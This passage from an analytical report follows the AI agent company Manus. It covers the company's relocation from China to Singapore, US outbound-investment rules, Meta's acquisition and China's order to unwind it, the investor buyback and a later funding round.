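The company already had a Singapore entity, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., which dates from about 2023 and took over the operation of Manus outside China. Of about 120 employees in China, around 40 core technical staff transferred to Singapore, and most of the others lost their jobs. Chambers says that most of the China-based employees relocated, but this does not fit those figures. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, so well over half of them had either already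 worked abroad or joined after the move.

In July the company cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked users in mainland China. It also shelved a Chinese version of Manus, which it had announced earlier in the year as a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team.

The Internet Governance Project says that Butterfly Effect closed its Beijing and Wuhan offices, but its Beijing company remained on the Chinese register after the move. This later gave China a stronger basis for objecting to the sale, because part of the business was still legally based there.

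The company said it had been international from the start and moved to avoid foreign restrictions and keep using American models such as Claude. Xiao had also made a commercial case for selling abroad. In a podcast quoted by Trivium China, he estimated that overseas users would pay perhaps five times as much for software as Chinese users, multiplied this by an exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar, and got a market at least 35 times as large. This counts the exchange rate twice unless "five times" compares only the numbers in the prices, such as 10 yuan and 50 dollars, and not their value.

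These reasons do not explain the timing very well. Monica had sold to foreigners from Beijing and Wuhan for two years, and Manus had used Claude from there too. The planned Chinese version also suggests that the company had not meant to leave its home market when it launched Manus. But in the spring the company gained an American lead investor and then faced a Treasury inquiry. The Internet Governance Project argues that it moved, with Benchmark's guidance, to satisfy the American rules. This was probably the main reason, although nobody has published the discussions between Benchmark and the founders. Customers' trust was likely a factor too, given the early questions about whether Manus sent data to China.

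The move to Singapore could not fix the April deal, if that was its purpose, because the rule applies to a company as it was when the investment closed. The U.S. Treasury has made clear that an investor has no duty to keep watching a company in case it takes up covered work later. By the same reasoning, an investor should still owe a notice that was already due, even if the company later leaves China.

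The move may not have freed the company from the rule for its next round. Chinese citizens count as Chinese investors wherever they live, unless they are also U.S. citizens or permanent residents. While drafting the rule, the U.S. Treasury rejected a request to exclude people who had left China, because this would have created a loophole. Unless the founders had changed their status, Chinese shareholders probably still owned more than half of Butterfly Effect after it moved.

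The U.S. Treasury exempts an American buyer that acquires every Chinese-held share, as long as the company does not fall under the rule afterwards. A company still run from Beijing would fail that condition even with an American owner, but one run from Singapore could meet it. The move therefore helped ZhenFund and the other early investors more with a possible sale of the whole company to an American buyer than with another American funding round.

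## The sale to Meta, China's order to undo it and the buyback

On 29 December 2025, Butterfly Effect announced that Manus was joining Meta. The companies had agreed the deal in about ten days, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). They never published a price, but Bloomberg's sources put it at more than $2 billion, and Chambers cites a press estimate of $2.5 billion. Less than two weeks before the announcement, Butterfly Effect had reported a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $125 million, so by Bloomberg's figure Meta paid more than 16 times that.

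Meta planned to keep selling Manus as a separate service and to put agents into its own products, including the Meta AI assistant. Xiao was to report to Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, rather than the head of its AI research lab. The Decoder (2025) took this as a sign that Meta wanted a product more than a research team. It also reported that the founders sold because expanding worldwide without a partner like Meta would have been difficult and expensive. That is believable given that Manus had processed 147 trillion tokens and started 80 million virtual computers, about 1.8 million tokens per computer, and Butterfly Effect had to pay other companies for much of that computing.

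Fortune reported that a Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. ZhenFund, Tencent and HSG therefore could not keep any stake. This condition fitted the American exemption for a full buyout of Chinese shareholders.

### What the sale was worth to early investors

A 1% stake in Butterfly Effect was worth $5 million at the April 2025 valuation of about $500 million, and $20 million at $2 billion. An investor who paid $1 million for 1% in the November 2024 round would have held about 0.85% after Benchmark's round, which would have brought in $17 million.

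This calculation is not ZhenFund's actual return, which has no published figure and would depend on the size of its stake, what it paid for its shares and how the contract divided the price among shareholders and staff. But the fund seems to have received its money. OFweek's *一觉醒来，Manus要被国内大佬买回来了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the investment firms passed the proceeds on to their own backers and that Tencent also collected its share.

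### From the ministry's inquiry to the order

On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would work with other departments to assess whether the sale complied with rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. Chambers points out that this was not a finding that anyone had broken the law. Press reports in the following weeks suggested that officials were also looking at tax and currency flows, but the government never confirmed this.

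In late March, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's leaders could not leave China. Officials had interviewed two executives and advised them to stay for now. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Chambers describes the advice as guidance, not a formal exit ban. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, names the two as Xiao and Ji and calls the measure a border control. The difference probably mattered little to them, because the same government was about to rule on the sale of their company.

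On 27 April, the office that reviews foreign investment for national security, part of China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project". It ordered the parties "to revoke the acquisition deal", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). It gave no reasons. According to the law firm O'Melveny's memo *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), China had never before used its 2021 rules for these reviews to make anyone undo a completed deal.

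The Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected. Chambers doubts it surprised the companies. The rules let the parties consult the office, answer its questions, change their plans or accept conditions, so an outright ban probably means such talks failed.

The order came roughly 70 working days after the ministry's announcement, which is consistent with a full review. According to Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, the three stages of a full review last 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the last can be extended. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) says the review began in April, but three stages would hardly have fitted into that month.

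### Why a Singapore base did not put the deal out of reach

China's security review covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in the country. A foreign investor is supposed to file before taking control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important information technology, internet services or "key technologies". Control means owning more than half of the shares, or having enough influence over decisions, staff, finances or technology by other means. Meta was buying the whole company, so it would clearly have control. It was much less clear that buying a Singapore company counted as investing in China.

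The office has not explained its reasoning, but Chambers offers a plausible reconstruction. Engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, and then the core team and the business moved to Singapore. The office referred to a "project" rather than to shares in a particular company, so it could treat the work in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. On this view, Meta was indirectly acquiring something made in China, and a parent company in the Cayman Islands makes no difference because the test is where people built the technology and who ends up controlling it.

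Chambers admits a gap in this argument. The rules refer to acquiring a "domestic enterprise", and the office never said which one Meta had acquired. The Beijing company's continued registration would help the government's case, but Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) says the original Chinese company no longer existed by the time of the sale. If so, the office was relying almost entirely on the product's history. No court will settle the point, because Chinese law makes these decisions final.

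The other laws on the ministry's list would have been harder to use. O'Melveny notes that export controls and data rules don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. The market regulator could have done so through a competition case, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. Morgan Lewis adds that China's catalogue of controlled technologies has no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, however, thinks that algorithms and system designs developed in China may have needed approval before they went to a foreign buyer.

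Morgan Lewis says China's practical ability to make an American company comply, as distinct from its legal authority, depends on how many ties the parties still have to China, such as the buyer's suppliers and revenue there, the founders' families, and any remaining staff or customers. In this case, two of the three founders were in China and apparently could not leave.

### Beijing's case and the charge of Singapore-washing

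Chinese state media suggested a reason, accusing the company of going abroad "shower-style" (洗澡式出海), meaning that it had washed off its Chinese identity to escape regulation. In English, critics call it "Singapore-washing" when Chinese technology companies move to Singapore on paper but keep close ties to China. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany saw the case as a turning point that showed Beijing would no longer tolerate such attempts to get round its rules.

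The term does not fit Butterfly Effect very well. Its founders and core engineers had left China, so the move was not just on paper. The Chinese government seems to have objected mainly because the company had left and was taking its people and technology to an American competitor. The Decoder reported that some officials had held up Manus as proof of China's strength in AI and were frustrated to see the United States get it.

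Zhou suggests four concerns behind the decision: the loss of advanced technology, the loss of data and talent, the apparent evasion of Chinese rules, and the help the deal would give the United States in a strategic competition. The data concern looks weak because Monica and Manus sold almost entirely to customers abroad, and Zhou cites only unspecified reports that their systems depended on data connected to China. The technology concern is stronger but still limited, since Manus relied heavily on an American company's model and Ji had published many of the methods behind its harness.

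The worry about evasion is more convincing. Morgan Lewis argues that a successful sale would have shown other founders how to get round the security review. China could then have spent public money on research and on training engineers, only for companies to restructure and take the results abroad. Chambers makes a similar case from the point of view of a Chinese disputes lawyer, who worries about teams that use China's cheap engineers, electricity and infrastructure to build a product and then "change the shell" and cash out. It adds that a giant like Meta may buy a young company to remove a possible competitor. The obvious objection is that Butterfly Effect's founders had done the work, private investors had put in the money, and they had received no clear warning that a sale like this was forbidden.

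Meta said that the purchase had complied with the law. Whether it complied with Chinese law depends on whether the duty to file applied to a Singapore target. Meta presumably thought it did not. O'Melveny uses the case as an example of the government's power to review deals that nobody has reported to it. O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis now suggest that buyers consider approaching the NDRC before closing. Chambers goes further and advises making approval a condition of the sale. That would be difficult in a deal struck in ten days, since the full review can take five months or more.

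Morgan Lewis also thinks American rules helped cause the problem. Since January 2025, US investors have had reason to demand that a Chinese start-up close its domestic company, move its staff and stop serving Chinese customers before they invest. Each of those steps reduces the regulatory risk in Washington but looks to Beijing like an organised removal of technology. China's claim of authority then gives the US Treasury a new reason to treat the company as Chinese. For Butterfly Effect, this last effect is probably smaller than Morgan Lewis suggests, because the company's Chinese shareholders already gave the Treasury a reason.

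Bloomberg's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the ruling would send a chill through China's AI sector. That is probably right about sales to American buyers, but it was wrong about investment from inside China, at least for Manus, which raised more money six months later than it ever had before.

### Undoing a finished sale

The office had ordered the parties to restore the situation that existed before the deal. By then Meta had paid, the investment firms had reportedly distributed the money, and the two businesses had started to merge.

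Meta and Manus began by separating their operations. In June, press reports described a data firewall between them, and Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* says Meta blocked Manus staff from its internal systems.

The ownership was harder to reverse. A venture firm invests through separate funds, each with its own backers, and it can't easily ask them to return cash it has already paid out. This made it hard for every seller to return Meta's money and take back the same shares. OFweek, relaying a report by The Information, wrote in June that ZhenFund and HSG planned instead to buy the shares with newly raised money at the price Meta had paid, and that Tencent would join them.

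This would let the backers of the older funds keep their gains, while those providing the new money would take on the risk of owning the company at a $2 billion valuation. For every percentage point that ZhenFund sold and bought back, one of its funds would have received about $20 million and another would have paid the same amount, leaving the firm's stake unchanged.

In July, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, with a stake below 50%. Dina (2026) relays the report in *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* and says the arrangement would keep any one investor from controlling the company. New investors could join, and some former investors would stay out.

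According to OFweek, Benchmark chose not to take part in the buyback, so the Chinese investors would end up with a larger share than before. There is no sign that Benchmark had to give up its proceeds. If it invested $60 million, as Interconnected guessed, its stake of 10.4% to 12% would have brought in $208 million to $240 million at Meta's price. That would be about four times its money in eight months, despite the Treasury inquiry and the order from Beijing.

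The company first publicly confirmed the split on 11 August, when it told users that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently again. According to TechNode's *Manus Says It Will Resume Operating as an Independent Company* (2026), the company would delete everything created in the affected accounts since 29 December 2025, the day of the Meta announcement, to meet "regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions". The deletion would run from 23 to 24 August. Users could download a backup beforehand and restore it from 25 August. Those who missed the deadline could lose eight months of work.

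On 1 September, the company announced that it had formally returned to independence under its original founders. A person close to the deal later told Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent, HSG and other investors had raised new money and bought the shares from Meta, which got its money back. Caixin Global also reported that the buyback was complete, that the price was $2 billion and that ZhenFund was among the buyers. The companies have not disclosed the price or how much each investor paid. It is also unclear how the founders and employees, who had presumably sold their shares to Meta, got their stakes back.

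The price looks low for a business that had grown so much. The Information put annualized revenue at about $500 million in June, so the buyers would have paid around four times that, while Meta had paid around sixteen times annual revenue. Meta had little bargaining power, because it had to sell and Beijing was unlikely to accept another foreign buyer. But some of the growth may have come from being part of Meta, and the buyers could not be sure it would last.

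### The October 2026 round

On 8 October 2026, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and IDG Capital, a long-established investor in Chinese start-ups, led the round. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose its valuation or how it would use the money. Lianhe Zaobao reported a post-money valuation of $4 billion, and its source said that all of the $500 million was new money for the company and none went towards paying Meta.

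At those figures, the new shares made up 12.5% of the company, or slightly more because the round exceeded $500 million. An existing investor's 10% stake would have fallen to about 8.75% if it bought no new shares, and keeping the stake at 10% would have required investing about $50 million. ZhenFund took part, but the size of its investment is not public, so its share may have risen or fallen.

The October round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new cash, 75% more than the buyers had reportedly paid Meta. A 1% stake that cost $20 million in the buyback was worth about $35 million after the round, even with dilution. Unlike the money ZhenFund received from Meta, this second gain exists only on paper until somebody buys the shares.

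The person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that everyone had won, because Beijing had stopped the sale, the company was now mainly in Chinese hands, Meta had its money back and the investors had been paid. But Meta lost a product it had spent months integrating, two founders spent part of the year unable to travel, and users had to move their own data.

Both men's travel restrictions have ended, according to people who spoke to the newspaper. Xiao was in Singapore, where the company still has its overseas head office, on 28 September for the release of Manus 2.0. But on the day of the funding announcement, the company advertised 17 kinds of job in product, research, operations and growth, all in Beijing. It is also reportedly preparing a product for the Chinese market, which it had given up on in 2025. That product will probably need Chinese models in place of Claude.

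The investors' next chance to sell may be a stock market listing. The Information reported in June that the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters report with the sum in Singapore dollars, quotes a source saying the company would not start that process until 2027 at the earliest.
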